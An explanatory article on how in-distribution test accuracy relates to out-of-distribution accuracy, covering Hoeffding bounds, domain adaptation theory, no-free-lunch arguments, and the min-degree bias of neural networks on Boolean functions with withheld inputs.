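# Generalisation to unseen inputs and what in-distribution accuracy implies about out-of-distribution accuracy

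## What a test score guarantees, and the problem of unseen inputs

In machine learning, generalisation is a trained model's ability to give correct answers on inputs it was not trained on. Researchers usually measure it with a test set, a collection of labelled examples that they keep out of training and use only to count mistakes. The model's accuracy is the share of test examples it gets right. This is a good guide to how the model will do on further examples from the same source, and a short calculation shows how good. No comparable result holds for examples from another source without further assumptions, and much of the research concerns which assumptions are enough and how often real data meet them.

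*A theory of learning from different domains* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2010) uses a spam filter as an example, and this section does the same. An email provider gathers mail from its current users, marks each message as spam or not, trains a filter on most of the messages and keeps 10,000 for the test. The labelled messages are drawn from the training distribution, D, which is a probability distribution over pairs of message and label. Then a new user signs up whose mail follows a different distribution, D′. Messages from D are in-distribution (ID), messages from D′ are out-of-distribution (OOD), and the difference between D and D′ is a distribution shift. An OOD message need not look unusual, because the term describes only where the message came from, and the new user can receive the same newsletter as a current user.

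Training normally means empirical risk minimisation (ERM). The provider would like the rule with the lowest expected error on D, but it has only m examples, so it looks for the rule f that minimises the average (1/m) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ), where the loss ℓ is 1 for a mistake and 0 for a correct answer. Suppose that, among the current users, only spammers write about prescriptions. Using the word "prescription" to predict spam then lowers the average loss, so the filter comes to rely on it. But the new user runs a pharmacy, where legitimate messages also mention prescriptions. The word is a spurious feature, meaning one that predicts the label in the training data but not, or not in the same way, elsewhere. Testing on D can't reveal this, because the test messages come from the same users as the training messages, so relying on the word raises the filter's test score.

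### The guarantee for data from the same source

Take the finished filter and run it on the n test messages, writing 1 for each mistake and 0 for each correct answer. If the messages are independent draws from D, the average of these numbers is an estimate of the filter's true error on D. Hoeffding's inequality, from 1963, limits how far off the estimate can be. For n independent quantities between 0 and 1, the probability that their average lies ε or more from its expected value is at most 2 exp(−2nε²). Setting this probability equal to δ and solving gives

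ε = √( ln(2/δ) / (2n) ),

which is the form that *PAC Bayesian Performance Guarantees for Deep (Stochastic) Networks in Medical Imaging* (2021) applies to classifiers. With n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, ε comes to 0.0136. A filter that scores 95% therefore has a true accuracy on D between about 93.6% and 96.4%, with 95% confidence: over repeated draws of the test set, an interval built this way misses the truth at most one time in twenty. The size of the model does not enter, nor does the way the provider trained it. The margin shrinks only with the square root of n, so 100 messages give 13.6 points either way and a million give 0.14.

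The provider has to choose the filter before the test messages come in. *When Is Accuracy Evidence?* (2026) states that Hoeffding's rule does not automatically hold when the same sample is used both to fit a classifier and to score it. Guarantees for that case must cover every classifier that training might have picked, and they are much weaker. For a linear classifier with 100 input features and 10,000 examples, the paper's guarantee without a held-out test set has a margin of about 72 percentage points.

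The other condition is that the test messages are drawn independently from the population of interest. André, Heitz and colleagues (2026) state this assumption at the start of *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis*, their study of confidence intervals on 24 medical imaging tasks. Even under this assumption, they found that popular interval methods needed from a few dozen to several thousand cases to become reliable. Hoeffding's interval is wide but valid at every sample size.

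When the source changes, this second condition fails, and more test data do not fix it. Another million messages from the old users would measure the filter's error to within a fraction of a percentage point, but only on the old users' mail. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) write in *Accuracy on the Line* that a small test error certifies performance only on new samples from exactly the training distribution.

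### Bounds for a pair of distributions

*Generalization on the Unseen, Logic Reasoning and Degree Curriculum* (Abbe, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) defines generalisation using separate distributions for training and testing. A learning method produces a model from m examples drawn from a distribution μ₁. The method generalises from μ₁ to μ₂ at level ε if the expected loss on a test input drawn from μ₂ is at most ε. Ordinary generalisation is the case μ₁ = μ₂.

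How far apart can a model's accuracies on D and D′ be? The simplest answer uses the total variation distance, TV(D, D′), which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any one set of message-label pairs. The pairs that a filter f classifies correctly form such a set, and the filter's accuracy is the probability of that set. So

|acc_D(f) − acc_D′(f)| ≤ TV(D, D′).

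For a filter with 95% accuracy on D and a distance of 0.3, the inequality allows any accuracy on D′ from 65% to 100%. No proof could give a narrower range from the same two numbers, because both ends can be reached. If 30% of the old users' mail, all of it correctly classified, is replaced with messages that the filter gets wrong, the new mailbox is at distance 0.3 and the filter scores exactly 65% on it. A different replacement gives a mailbox at the same distance on which the filter scores 100%.

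Total variation has a further drawback, which is that nobody can estimate it reliably from finite samples of arbitrary distributions. It also counts differences between D and D′ that no filter under consideration could ever trip over. Ben-David and colleagues therefore replace it with a distance that depends on the class H of rules from which the learner chooses. Any two rules in H disagree on some set of messages. The new distance, written d_HΔH, is twice the largest difference between the probabilities that D and D′ give to such a disagreement set. Their bound on the error of any rule h in H is, leaving out a term for sampling error,

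err_D′(h) ≤ err_D(h) + ½ d_HΔH(D, D′) + λ,

where λ is the joint error, the smallest total of err_D and err_D′ that any single rule in H achieves.

To prove the bound, let h* be the rule that achieves λ. On D′, the error of h is at most the error of h* plus the share of messages on which h and h* disagree. By definition, that share differs between D′ and D by at most half of d_HΔH. On D, h and h* can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, so they disagree on a share of at most err_D(h) + err_D(h*). Combining these three inequalities gives the bound.

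In the pharmacist's case, λ is small because a filter that ignores "prescription" and looks at other signs would do well for everybody. But the divergence is large, since this filter and the one that relies on the word disagree on hardly any of the old mail and on much of the pharmacist's. The provider could detect this divergence without labels by training a second classifier to tell the old users' messages from the pharmacist's; the better it does, the larger the divergence. λ does depend on the labels, because whether one filter suits both mailboxes depends on what the pharmacist regards as spam.

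The bound is weak as a practical guarantee. For linear filters on 100 features, with 10,000 unlabelled messages from each distribution, its sampling term alone is about 1.8, which makes the bound uninformative because an error rate cannot exceed 1. With ten million messages from each distribution, the term falls to 0.07. Miller and colleagues also object that bounds of this type limit the gap between ID and OOD accuracy but don't predict any trend within that limit.

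### Inputs that training never covers

Suppose the old users received no mail in Portuguese, and a fifth of the new user's mail is in Portuguese. Portuguese messages then have probability 0 under D and 0.2 under D′, so the total variation distance is at least 0.2. If all of the new user's mail is in Portuguese, the distance is 1 and, as far as the bound shows, accuracy on it could be anywhere from 0% to 100%.

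No better bound exists without an assumption about how the unseen messages relate to the seen ones. Suppose the training and test data contain no Portuguese. Let f be the true rule for labelling spam, and let g be a rule that gives the opposite answer on every Portuguese message and agrees with f on everything else. Both rules produce the same training data, so the learner ends up with the same filter and the same test score whichever rule is true. On any Portuguese message, this filter is right under one rule and wrong under the other. Its error rates on Portuguese mail under the two rules therefore add up to 1, so at least one of them is half or more. More training data without Portuguese cannot help, since f and g agree on all of it. Abbe and colleagues, who study logical functions with part of the inputs withheld, write that "all bets are off" in such a region.

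Whether learning carries over to a new test distribution depends on the support of the training distribution, which is the set of inputs that have any chance of appearing in training. *Hierarchical Domain Generalization* (2026) proves that learning carries over to any fixed test distribution when every input has positive probability in training and the list of candidate rules is finite. It also proves that when the support is infinite but excludes at least one input, there are cases in which every learner fails, at every sample size.

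### The no-free-lunch argument

The argument from two rules becomes more general if we count every possible rule. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, use bowls of oatmeal as an example. A bowl is hot or cold, bright or dull, and reeking or not, which makes eight kinds, and each kind is either tasty or not. A learner has tasted six of the eight, which leaves four possible labellings of the other two. Whatever the learner predicts, it gets both bowls right under one labelling, exactly one right under two, and both wrong under the last. Its average error over the four labellings is ½, as is that of every other learner, including one that deliberately predicts against the pattern so far.

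Wolpert (1996), in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*, proved a general result about off-training-set error, meaning error on inputs that did not occur in training. Averaged over all targets, no learning method beats any other, so cross-validation, which picks the method that does best on held-out parts of the data, does no better than picking the method that does worst. Wolpert also showed that a low training error, a simple class of rules and a large training set do not together make low off-training-set error probable.

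Wolpert's no-free-lunch theorem is consistent with Hoeffding's inequality, whose guarantee holds for every possible target Wolpert considers. When there are many possible inputs, nearly all of those targets look like coin flips. Under them, a filter would score about 50% on its test set, and that score would accurately reflect its poor performance. The no-free-lunch average describes the performance to expect before anyone has seen a test score.

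The average is also the weak point of the argument, because weighting all labellings equally assumes that seen examples carry no information about unseen ones. Under that assumption, it is unsurprising that all learners tie. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that Wolpert needs to justify the equal weights and has not done so. They accept a more modest conclusion that doesn't require averaging, which is that for any method that works from data alone, there is a situation in which it does badly and some other method does well. Every learner is biased towards one kind of rule and succeeds where that bias fits the facts.

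That reply defends learning when all the data come from a single source, but it helps less with the Portuguese mail. *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?* (2026) separates the two problems well. If the world is smooth or sparse, a seen input provides evidence about nearby inputs, and the no-free-lunch theorem no longer applies to new draws from the training distribution. But smoothness is a local property, and extrapolation involves inputs far from the data. The paper gives pairs of processes that are infinitely differentiable and simple to write down, but that differ outside a window of data and can't be reliably told apart from the data within it. So someone who rejects Wolpert's equal weights, as most people reasonably do, still faces the problem of f and g.

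### Looking at the new inputs without labels

The provider might do better by reading the new user's mail before adjusting the filter. Domain adaptation is learning from labelled data from one source for use on another, and in the version discussed here the learner also gets unlabelled inputs from the new source. In *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010) examined three assumptions under which this might work: that the divergence between the two sets of inputs is small, that the joint error λ is small, and that the same input would get the same label in either source. Much of the work on domain adaptation starts from the last assumption, known as covariate shift.

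Their main construction places points along a line at small, equal distances. The source contains only the odd-numbered points, all labelled 0, and the target contains only the even-numbered ones. Any interval holds about the same share of each, so the divergence is tiny for threshold rules, which answer 1 below some cut-off and 0 above it. Covariate shift also holds, though trivially, because no point belongs to both. But the even points could all be labelled 0 or all be labelled 1, and the learner sees the same data either way. Whatever rule it learns, its target error rates under the two labellings add up to 1. So for any learner and any sample size, there is a labelling under which the learner has at least an even chance of getting half or more of the target wrong.

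A similar construction, confined to a short interval of the line, shows that covariate shift and a small joint error are not enough either. The earlier bound shows that small divergence and small joint error are enough together. Covariate shift therefore cannot replace either of these two conditions, and it is not needed when both hold.

The paper also shows that a popular remedy, giving more weight to training examples that resemble the target, can hurt as much as it helps. Suppose the source covers the interval from 0 to 1 evenly and the target covers only a short stretch at the right-hand end. The source labels are 1 everywhere except on a stretch twice as long, just before the target's, where they are 0. A threshold rule has to misclassify one of these two stretches of the source, and ERM misclassifies the shorter one, answering 0 throughout the target. Reweighting makes it answer 1 there.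 With the same data available to the learner in both cases, reweighting cuts the target error from 100% to 0% if the true target labels are 1, and raises it from 0% to 100% if they are 0.

### Assumptions that restore a guarantee

Most proposals assume a link between seen and unseen inputs, and some assume a stronger link than others. *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory* (2026) lists the classical assumptions: data from the test distribution, a test support that lies inside the training support, or known causal structure. Even when the training support contains the test support, the training data may include no examples of some test inputs. If one in a billion messages in the training distribution is in Portuguese, the support includes Portuguese messages, but the filter was probably never trained on one. Ben-David and Urner show in *On the Hardness of Domain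 Adaptation* that even under very strong assumptions about how source and target relate, the number of examples required grows without limit as the set of possible inputs grows.

Another assumption is that the sources themselves are a random sample. If each user is drawn independently from a population of users, performance on past users is evidence about performance on the next one, just as performance on past messages is evidence about performance on the next message. *Finding lost DG* (Li, Gouk and Hospedales, 2022) uses this assumption to prove a bound on the average error over new sources. One term in the bound is 3√(ln(2/δ)/(2n)), where n is the number of sources. At δ = 0.05, this term is about 1.3 for ten users, so the bound guarantees nothing, even with a million messages from each. With ten thousand users, the term falls to about 0.04. A useful guarantee therefore depends on having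 many different sources in the training data, and many datasets have only a handful.

Stronger regularity assumptions can also support guarantees about unseen inputs. *Into the danger zone* (2026) studies holomorphic functions, whose values on a small region determine their values everywhere else, and derives rates at which error shrinks well outside the training range. The f-and-g construction fails here because no holomorphic g can match f on the training range and differ from it elsewhere. Some problems in physics involve such functions, but spam filtering does not. Symmetry is a weaker assumption of the same kind. If the answer does not depend on the order of the inputs, as when checking whether a list contains an odd number of ones, a learner with this symmetry built in needs to see only one ordering of each list.

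All of these assumptions are hard to check. *PAC-Bayesian Domain Adaptation Bounds for Multiclass Learners* (2022) surveys the assumptions in use and observes that most are untestable in practice. The alternative is to label some data from the new source, so that Hoeffding's inequality applies again, now to D′. A hundred labelled messages from the pharmacist would give the filter's accuracy there to within 13.6 points either way, a narrower range than 65% to 100%.

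### How far accuracy falls, and which model stays ahead

Besides how much accuracy one model loses, people often want to know whether the better of two models on the test set is still better on other data. A provider deciding whether to switch on a filter for a new user needs to know how accurate it will be for that user, but a provider that has already decided to use one of two filters only needs to know which is more accurate.

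How far accuracy falls on new inputs does not determine which filter will be more accurate on them, or vice versa. Two filters might fall from 95% and 90% to 75% and 70%, a serious loss that leaves the choice between them unchanged. The total variation bound does not guarantee that the ranking will hold. If the distance between the test distribution and the new one is 0.3, and the two filters make their mistakes on different messages, the first could drop to 65% while the second rises to 100%.

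Model rankings carry over to new data in some studies but not in others. *SHELF* (2026), a benchmark of synthetic library records, argues that a benchmark can rank models usefully even if their scores don't transfer. It compares text-embedding models, which turn texts into lists of numbers. On classification by subject, their ranking on the synthetic records had a correlation of 0.877 with their ranking on one natural collection and 0.777 with that on another. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) found less agreement for language models. Between tests of common sense and the practical tasks those tests are supposed to inform, a model typically moved six or seven places in the ranking, and the top three had little overlap. That comparison changed the task as well as the data, which makes a ranking harder to preserve than changing only the source of the data. For image classifiers, Miller and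 colleagues often found that OOD accuracy was well below ID accuracy but the order of models was stable, with results close to a rising straight line when they plotted one accuracy against the other on a suitable scale.

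## Boolean functions with part of the inputs withheld

In the spam example with Portuguese mail, two rules, f and g, fitted the training data equally well, but any training method produces only one filter. Abbe and colleagues study which one training produces, for functions simple enough that they can often derive the answer.

The target function f takes d bits, x₁ to x_d, each +1 or −1, so there are 2^d possible inputs. The learner is given the correct value of f on every input outside a withheld set U, called the unseen domain. It fits all of these values exactly, so it cannot fail because of unlucky sampling or lack of capacity. Any function that agrees with f outside U fits every training example and is called an interpolator, whatever its values on U. Training picks one of these interpolators. Its tendency to favour one kind is its implicit bias, which alone determines how well the learner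 does on U in this setting.

Generalisation on the unseen (GOTU) is the error that results. If g is the learned function and the loss is the squared difference,

GOTU(f, g, U) = average of (g(x) − f(x))² over all x in U.

Training data for logic and arithmetic tasks can easily omit part of the input space, because the number of possible inputs doubles with every extra bit. Abbe and colleagues mention a voting rule that a network learns from polarised voters and then has to apply to voters who aren't polarised.

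### Degree profile and min-degree interpolator

Every function of ±1 bits is a weighted sum of monomials, which are products of distinct bits:

f(x) = Σ_T f̂(T) ∏_{i∈T} x_i.

The sum runs over all subsets T of the bits, and the empty subset gives the constant term. No squares appear, because x_i² is always 1. The coefficient f̂(T) is the average of f(x) ∏_{i∈T} x_i over all 2^d inputs. The degree of a monomial is the number of bits in it. For example, the majority vote of three voters is ½(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − x₁x₂x₃), which has degree 3.

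The degree profile of a function lists the sum of its squared coefficients at each degree, starting from the highest. Three-bit majority has one coefficient of size ½ at degree 3 and three of that size at degree 1, and its other coefficients are zero, so its profile is (¼, 0, ¾, 0). If two functions have different profiles, the one with the smaller entry at the first place where they differ has the lower profile. The min-degree interpolator is the interpolator with the lowest profile. It is unique because the average of two different interpolators with the same profile would also be an interpolator and would have a lower profile.

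Suppose x₁ is +1 throughout training and the target is x₁x₂ + x₁x₃x₄. Dropping x₁ from the target leaves its values on the training data unchanged and gives the min-degree interpolator, x₂ + x₃x₄. The interpolator x₁x₂ + x₃x₄ also has degree 2, but its squared degree-2 coefficients sum to 2 instead of 1.

### Three voters

Three voters decide by majority, where voter i's vote xᵢ is +1 for yes and −1 for no. In the training data, voters 1 and 2 never both vote no, so the learner sees six of the eight possible inputs. The two with x₁ = x₂ = −1 are unseen.

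On the six seen inputs, at least one of the factors 1 − x₁ and 1 − x₂ is zero, so their product is zero too. Adding any multiple of that product to the majority function leaves its seen values unchanged. On three bits, every interpolator has the form

g(x) = ½(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − x₁x₂x₃) + (a + bx₃)(1 − x₁)(1 − x₂),

with one free number, a or b, for each of the two unseen inputs. Multiplying out gives x₁x₂x₃ the coefficient b − ½, so the choice b = ½ removes the degree-3 term altogether. At degree 2 there remain the coefficient a on x₁x₂ and −½ on each of x₁x₃ and x₂x₃. Their squares add up to a² + ½, which is smallest when a = 0. The min-degree interpolator is therefore

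g(x) = ½(x₁ + x₂ + 2x₃ − x₁x₃ − x₂x₃),

with profile (0, ½, 3/2, 0).

When voters 1 and 2 vote no and voter 3 votes yes, g is ½(−1 − 1 + 2 + 1 + 1) = +1, but the majority is −1, so the sign is wrong. When all three vote no, g is ½(−1 − 1 − 2 − 1 − 1) = −3. The majority is again −1, so the sign is right but the value is too low. g is off by 2 in both cases, so the GOTU error is 4.

Fixing voter 3 shows where these values come from. When voter 3 votes yes, the outcome is +1 for every seen combination of the other two votes, and g extends this to a constant +1. When voter 3 votes no, the outcome is +1 if the other two both vote yes and −1 if one of them votes no. Here g continues the straight line to −3 when both vote no. Both extensions are reasonable guesses from the six examples, but neither matches majority voting.

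### Why random features give this solution

Abbe and colleagues prove that one kind of network finds the min-degree interpolator. A random-features model has a single hidden layer whose weights stay at their random starting values:

g(x) = (1/√N) Σ a_i σ(⟨w_i, x⟩ + b_i).

Here σ is a fixed nonlinear function, the entries of w_i and b_i are Gaussian with variance 1/d, and training changes only the N numbers a_i. Gradient descent on the squared error, with small steps and every a_i starting at zero, converges to the interpolator with the smallest Σ a_i².

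A product of k bits can enter a random feature only by way of k weights multiplied together. Each weight has a typical size of 1/√d, so the squared coefficient of a degree-k monomial in a feature is of order d^(−k). To produce a given amount of that monomial in g, the a_i have to make up for this weakness. With very many features, the price of a function g in Σ a_i² is about

Σ_T ĝ(T)² d^|T|,

up to constant factors. Take d = 40 and set those factors to 1. Majority then costs ¾·40 + ¼·40³, or about 16,000, while the min-degree interpolator costs (3/2)·40 + ½·40², or 860. Both fit the training data, and the smallest fit avoids the degree-3 term.

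The theorem holds for targets that depend on a fixed number of bits. As N goes to infinity, the learned function becomes the min-degree interpolator plus an error that vanishes as d grows. The theorem also requires a suitable σ. With σ(z) = z², both x₁ and x₁x₂ have squared coefficients of order 1/d², so training does not favour the lower degree. The widely used ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero, expresses odd degrees from 3 upwards more weakly than the theorem requires. Abbe and colleagues trained models on x₁x₂x₃ + x₁x₄x₅x₆ with x₁ fixed at +1. A model with the polynomial σ(z) = (1 + z)⁶ learned the min-degree interpolator, x₂x₃ + x₄x₅x₆. The ReLU model also learned x₂x₃ for the first term, but split the second equally between x₄x₅x₆ and x₁x₄x₅x₆.

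### Linear networks

In a random-features model the hidden weights are fixed, which makes the analysis easier but leaves out much of ordinary training. Abbe and colleagues therefore also analyse linear networks, which multiply several layers of trainable weights but have no nonlinear activation σ. These networks compute a linear function, f(x) = c + Σ c_i x_i, but their training dynamics are nonlinear. Training withholds the inputs with x_k = −1, a test that *Learning to Reason with Neural Networks* (2022) calls the canonical holdout.

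With x_k fixed at +1, the data determine only the sum c + c_k, and the min-degree interpolator puts all of it into the constant term. Training from small initial weights gives nearly the same result. The last layer's constant learns quickly from the first step, while the gradient of every other parameter is scaled by other weights that are still close to zero. By the time those weights have grown, the constant already equals nearly the whole sum. The network's output on an unseen input is therefore off by about 2c_k, for a GOTU error of about 4c_k².

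Abbe and colleagues prove this for diagonal linear networks with two or more layers, in which each bit has its own chain of weights. They also prove it for two-layer fully connected networks whose last layer starts with larger weights than the first, and conjecture it for deeper ones. Their intuition covers the start of training at any depth, but they lack a proof for the middle phase, when the weights grow. In a four-layer experiment, the last layer's constant became dominant as they reduced the scale of the starting weights.

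### Experiments with Transformers

The theorems don't cover Transformers, the type of network behind current language models. In a Transformer, each position in a sequence computes weights over the other positions and takes in a weighted average of their contents, an operation called attention. Abbe and colleagues trained an encoder-only Transformer, in which every position can attend to every other, and a random-features model on three target functions of 15 bits. They trained on all the inputs that weren't withheld and repeated each run ten times.

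The first target was two-bit parity, x₁x₂, with the combination (−1, −1) withheld. Its min-degree interpolator is x₁ + x₂ − 1, which gives −3 on the withheld combination, where parity gives +1. The second target was x₁x₂ − 1.25x₂x₃ + 1.5x₃x₁, with the half of all inputs that satisfy x₁x₂x₃ = −1 withheld. Its min-degree interpolator, x₃ − 1.25x₁ + 1.5x₂, equals the negative of the target on every unseen input. The third was a sum of fifteen triple products, x₁x₂x₃ + x₂x₃x₄ and so on around a circle, with inputs where x₁ = x₂ = x₃ = −1 withheld. In all three cases, both models learned functions very close to the min-degree interpolator.

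The circular target is a good test of whether networks favour symmetry, because rotating the bits leaves the target unchanged but changes its min-degree interpolator. A learner biased towards symmetric functions could have recovered the target. The interpolator differs from the target by 8 on one input in eight, so its mean squared error over all inputs is 8. The Transformer's was 8.14. Abbe and colleagues also ran the majority example with 37 irrelevant bits added. The random-features model learned the function derived above, and the Transformer learned it with a small deviation. No network recovered the majority rule, even though it is more symmetric than the function they learned.

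### Leakage and other exceptions

Other networks stop part of the way. Multilayer perceptrons, which are plain networks of fully connected layers, learned mixtures of the target and its min-degree interpolator. For two-bit parity, such a mixture has the form

αx₁x₂ + (1 − α)(x₁ + x₂ − 1),

and Abbe and colleagues call α the leakage. A higher learning rate, meaning larger training steps, increased it. It stayed below 0.5 at every rate they tried, and that is not enough to help. On the withheld combination the mixture equals −3 + 4α, which has the correct sign only when α exceeds ¾.

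Changing how attention works had a larger effect. Language models that generate text usually use causal attention, in which each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions. Abbe and colleagues gave their Transformer causal attention, removed its explicit position information, and trained it on the product of two bits out of 16, with one of the two fixed at +1. In six of the eight placements they tried, leakage was 0.15 or less. It reached 0.55 when the pair was the first two bits and the first was fixed, and 0.47 when the pair was the last two and the last was fixed. They leave the reason open. If the leakage is α and x_j is the bit that still varies, the network's output on the unseen inputs is (1 − 2α)x_j, while the right answer is −x_j. At α = 0.5 the output is therefore zero and carries no information about the right answer. When Abbe and colleagues restored the position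 information, the largest leakage was 0.17.

The number of irrelevant bits also matters. On four-bit parity with one bit fixed, the Transformer almost recovered the true function when there were no irrelevant bits, but quickly stopped doing so as Abbe and colleagues added a few.

*What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (2023) reports a counterexample to the idea that models learn the min-degree interpolator. It trains a decoder-only Transformer, the type that generates text, on the logical AND of 20 bits. The last five bits are always 1 in training. Half the training inputs are all ones, and the other half have a single 0 among the first 15 bits. In the test inputs that contain a 0, it is among the last five bits instead. The min-degree interpolator ignores bits that never vary in training, so it would always answer 1 and score 50%, but the Transformer scored 100%. The paper's explanation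 is that attention can search all 20 positions for a 0 in one step, while leaving out the last five would add a complication. Multilayer perceptrons, which have no attention, did not reproduce the result.

Abbe and colleagues reply that this is a boundary case because all 20 bits are relevant, and that the min-degree bias returns when enough bits are irrelevant. Their results on four-bit parity support this. But the min-degree interpolator poorly describes a Transformer when the task depends on whether a constant bit matters, and with real data we don't know in advance how many inputs are irrelevant.

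Low sensitivity, a different notion of simplicity, accounts for both results. The sensitivity of a function at an input is the number of bits that change the output when flipped individually. *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (2026) proves that a Transformer with random parameters has probability zero of computing a function that is sensitive at every input, and its experiments show a similar tendency after training. Two-bit parity is sensitive at every input, since flipping x₁ always changes the answer. The sign of x₁ + x₂ − 1 is insensitive at (−1, −1), so on this task low sensitivity and low degree favour the same wrong function. On the AND task they favour different functions. Averaged over all inputs, the AND of 20 bits is about 24 times less sensitive than the AND of the first 15, because it is almost always 0. A tendency towards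 low sensitivity would therefore favour the function that the Transformer learned.

### Inputs with more than two values

Pushkin, Berthier and Abbe (2024), in *On the Minimal Degree Bias in Generalization on the Unseen*, examine whether the result requires binary inputs. They prove that random-features models still find an interpolator of minimal degree for arbitrary real inputs if the random weights are extremely small. They prove the same for weights of the usual size when the values of each input are evenly spaced points on the unit circle in the complex plane, of which +1 and −1 are the simplest case.

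When the inputs are ordinary numbers instead of ±1 bits, the model can fail to converge to the lowest-degree solution, even on a trivial target. Suppose the target is the constant 1, x₁ is 1 throughout training, and the other inputs take at least three values each. With σ(z) = (1 + z)², the model converges to (2/5)x₁ + 3/5 instead of 1. The square of a ±1 bit is always 1, but the square of an input with three or more values varies, so the model has to cancel out the squares of the irrelevant inputs. This makes a constant about as hard to represent as a degree-1 term, and the easiest solution uses some of each.

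Pushkin and colleagues also trained a Transformer on the product x₁x₂ with values −1, 0 and 1, where at least one of the two factors was always 1 in training. The min-degree interpolator is again x₁ + x₂ − 1. At a moderate learning rate, the Transformer's coefficients settled close to those of

½(x₁ + x₂ − x₁² + x₁x₂ − x₂² + x₁²x₂²),

which has degree 4. Pushkin and colleagues present this as a failure of the min-degree bias beyond the Boolean case, and it is one. But the polynomial is less complicated than it looks: on all nine combinations of values, it equals the smaller of x₁ and x₂. Taking the smaller of two values is what AND does with 0 and 1. So on this task, as on the AND of 20 bits, the Transformer found a rule that is simple to state and that a count of degrees makes look complicated. It was still the wrong rule, since the smaller of −1 and −1 is −1 and their product is 1.

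The min-degree interpolator predicts very well what a few types of network do with sparse functions of bits. Outside that range, it is one of several candidate predictors. None of them would have helped on two-bit parity, because the simple extension to the unseen inputs is wrong there.

### Attention masks built for the task

In *Making Transformers Logical*, Ma, Gordon and colleagues (2026) tried to change the implicit bias directly by adding a mask to attention. The mask is a table with one adjustable number M_ij for each pair of positions. Attention normally turns scores into weights with the softmax function, which takes their exponentials and scales them to add up to 1. Before this step, the method adds log σ(M_ij) to each score, where σ is here the sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The researchers started M_ij at 20 for pairs that should interact and at −20 for pairs that should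 not. A value of 20 has practically no effect, while −20 multiplies the weight by about two billionths before scaling. For two-bit parity, the mask lets only the first two bits interact. Training can adjust the mask along with the rest of the model.

The table gives the average accuracy on unseen inputs over five runs. For every method, accuracy on seen inputs was 100% for parity and majority and at least 93% for the circular target.

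| Task | Default Transformer | Same pattern in starting weights (two methods) | Random mask | Task mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-bit parity | 0% | 0%, 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Circular sum of triples | 4.1% | 59.1%, 0.2% | 0.9% | 99.2% |
| Three-voter majority | 60.1% | 64.2%, 70.0% | 60.0% | 100% |

On majority, the default network's score is not far from the 50% that the min-degree interpolator gets when scored by sign, although the runs varied widely. On parity, the default network's overall squared error was 1.41, while the min-degree interpolator's would be 4. If the test inputs are evenly spread, the network's output on the withheld combination was around −1.4, which is much less extreme than the interpolator's −3 but still has the wrong sign. On the weighted sum of pairs, the mask reduced the error on unseen inputs from 15.0 to 5.4 but did not eliminate it.

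The random mask has as many trainable parameters as the task mask, so extra parameters do not explain the gain. The middle column of the table shows that the right pattern is not always sufficient either. Ma and colleagues used two earlier methods to build nearly the same attention pattern into the starting values of the ordinary attention weights. On parity, these networks ended at 0%. Training moved their weights far from the pattern within ten passes through the data, whereas it hardly changed the mask.

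An obvious objection is that the mask supplies information that is missing from the data. If +1 means true, parity and AND agree on the three seen combinations of x₁ and x₂. Both give +1 for (+1, +1) and −1 when the bits differ. They differ only on (−1, −1), where parity gives +1 and AND gives −1. As with f and g in the spam example, training would have gone the same way under either target. If the target had been AND, the default Transformer would have scored 100% on the unseen inputs and the masked one 0%.

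The parity mask doesn't obviously give away the target function, because AND depends on the same two bits. It moves the network's implicit bias from one function to the other, and someone has to know that this is the right direction. For majority, Ma and colleagues used more than knowledge of the relevant bits. They noted that the min-degree interpolator relies on products of pairs, and blocked attention between different positions to prevent this. Someone also has to know how strong to make the mask. On parity, starting values of ±1 and ±5 left accuracy on unseen inputs at 0%, ±10 gave 59% on average and ±20 gave 100%. Accuracy on seen inputs was 100% at all four settings, so the training data gave no basis for choosing between them.

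Ma and colleagues accept much of this and call their premise "in effect an oracle assumption". Their result shows that a Transformer can represent the right function and that gradient descent can find it, so the default network does not fail for lack of capacity. It also shows that prior knowledge must be stored where training will not erase it. In their arithmetic experiments, such knowledge also helped when the test pairs came from the same distribution as the training pairs. With 0.4% of all pairs of three-digit numbers in training, a mask that aligned the digits raised the share of completely correct sums from 1% to 60%. More examples also raised the default Transformer's accuracy on these sums, but they could not do so on two-bit parity, because they would all repeat the same three combinations.

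A single architecture whose built-in preferences suited many logical tasks would remove the need to know the target in advance. *Can Transformers Really Do It All?* (2026) searched for architectures tuned to particular tasks and then tried them on others. Tuning greatly improved generalisation on the task itself, but the improvements did not carry over between algorithmic tasks, though they could carry over from one natural-language dataset to another.

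Symmetry is a more modest kind of prior knowledge, and it applies to more than one target. Abbe and colleagues retrained their Transformer on the circular sum of triples with a penalty for outputs that change when the bits change places. The error fell from 8.14 to 0.95, and the network recovered most of the missing triple product. How much symmetry helps depends on the target. In the majority example, knowing that all voters count equally determines the output for one of the two unseen inputs, the one on which the min-degree interpolator has the wrong sign. That input has two no votes and a yes, and the training data include a case with the same votes cast by different voters. Symmetry doesn't help with two-bit parity, because x₁x₂, AND and x₁ + x₂ − 1 all treat the two bits alike.

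## Parity on longer inputs: length as a withheld region

Length generalisation is correct performance on inputs longer than any seen in training. It matters because long examples are scarce. In *Exploring Length Generalization in Large Language Models*, Anil, Wu and colleagues (2022) measured the lengths of formal proofs and of solutions to mathematics problems in two collections, and found few long ones in either.

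Parity is a simple test task. For a string of ±1 bits, the answer is the product of the bits, which is +1 if the number of −1s is even and −1 if it is odd. Training on short strings and testing on longer ones would change the set of possible inputs, so Abbe and colleagues fix the number of bits at d and treat +1 as a blank, since multiplying by +1 changes nothing. The length of an input is then the number of −1s in it. Training uses only inputs of length at most r, which form the Hamming ball of radius r, written B_r. The longer inputs are the unseen domain.

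Counting −1s is a suitable way to measure length in this task because someone who reads the string from left to right and keeps a running answer has to change it at every −1 and can ignore every +1. Anil and colleagues define length in general as the number of such state changes, and they tested both versions of the task on language models.

### Parity in language models

Anil and colleagues fine-tuned four versions of LaMDA, a Google language model, with 244 million to 64 billion parameters. They trained the models on strings of 10 to 21 bits and tested them on strings of up to 40. All four did well at the training lengths but badly on longer strings, and model size made little difference.

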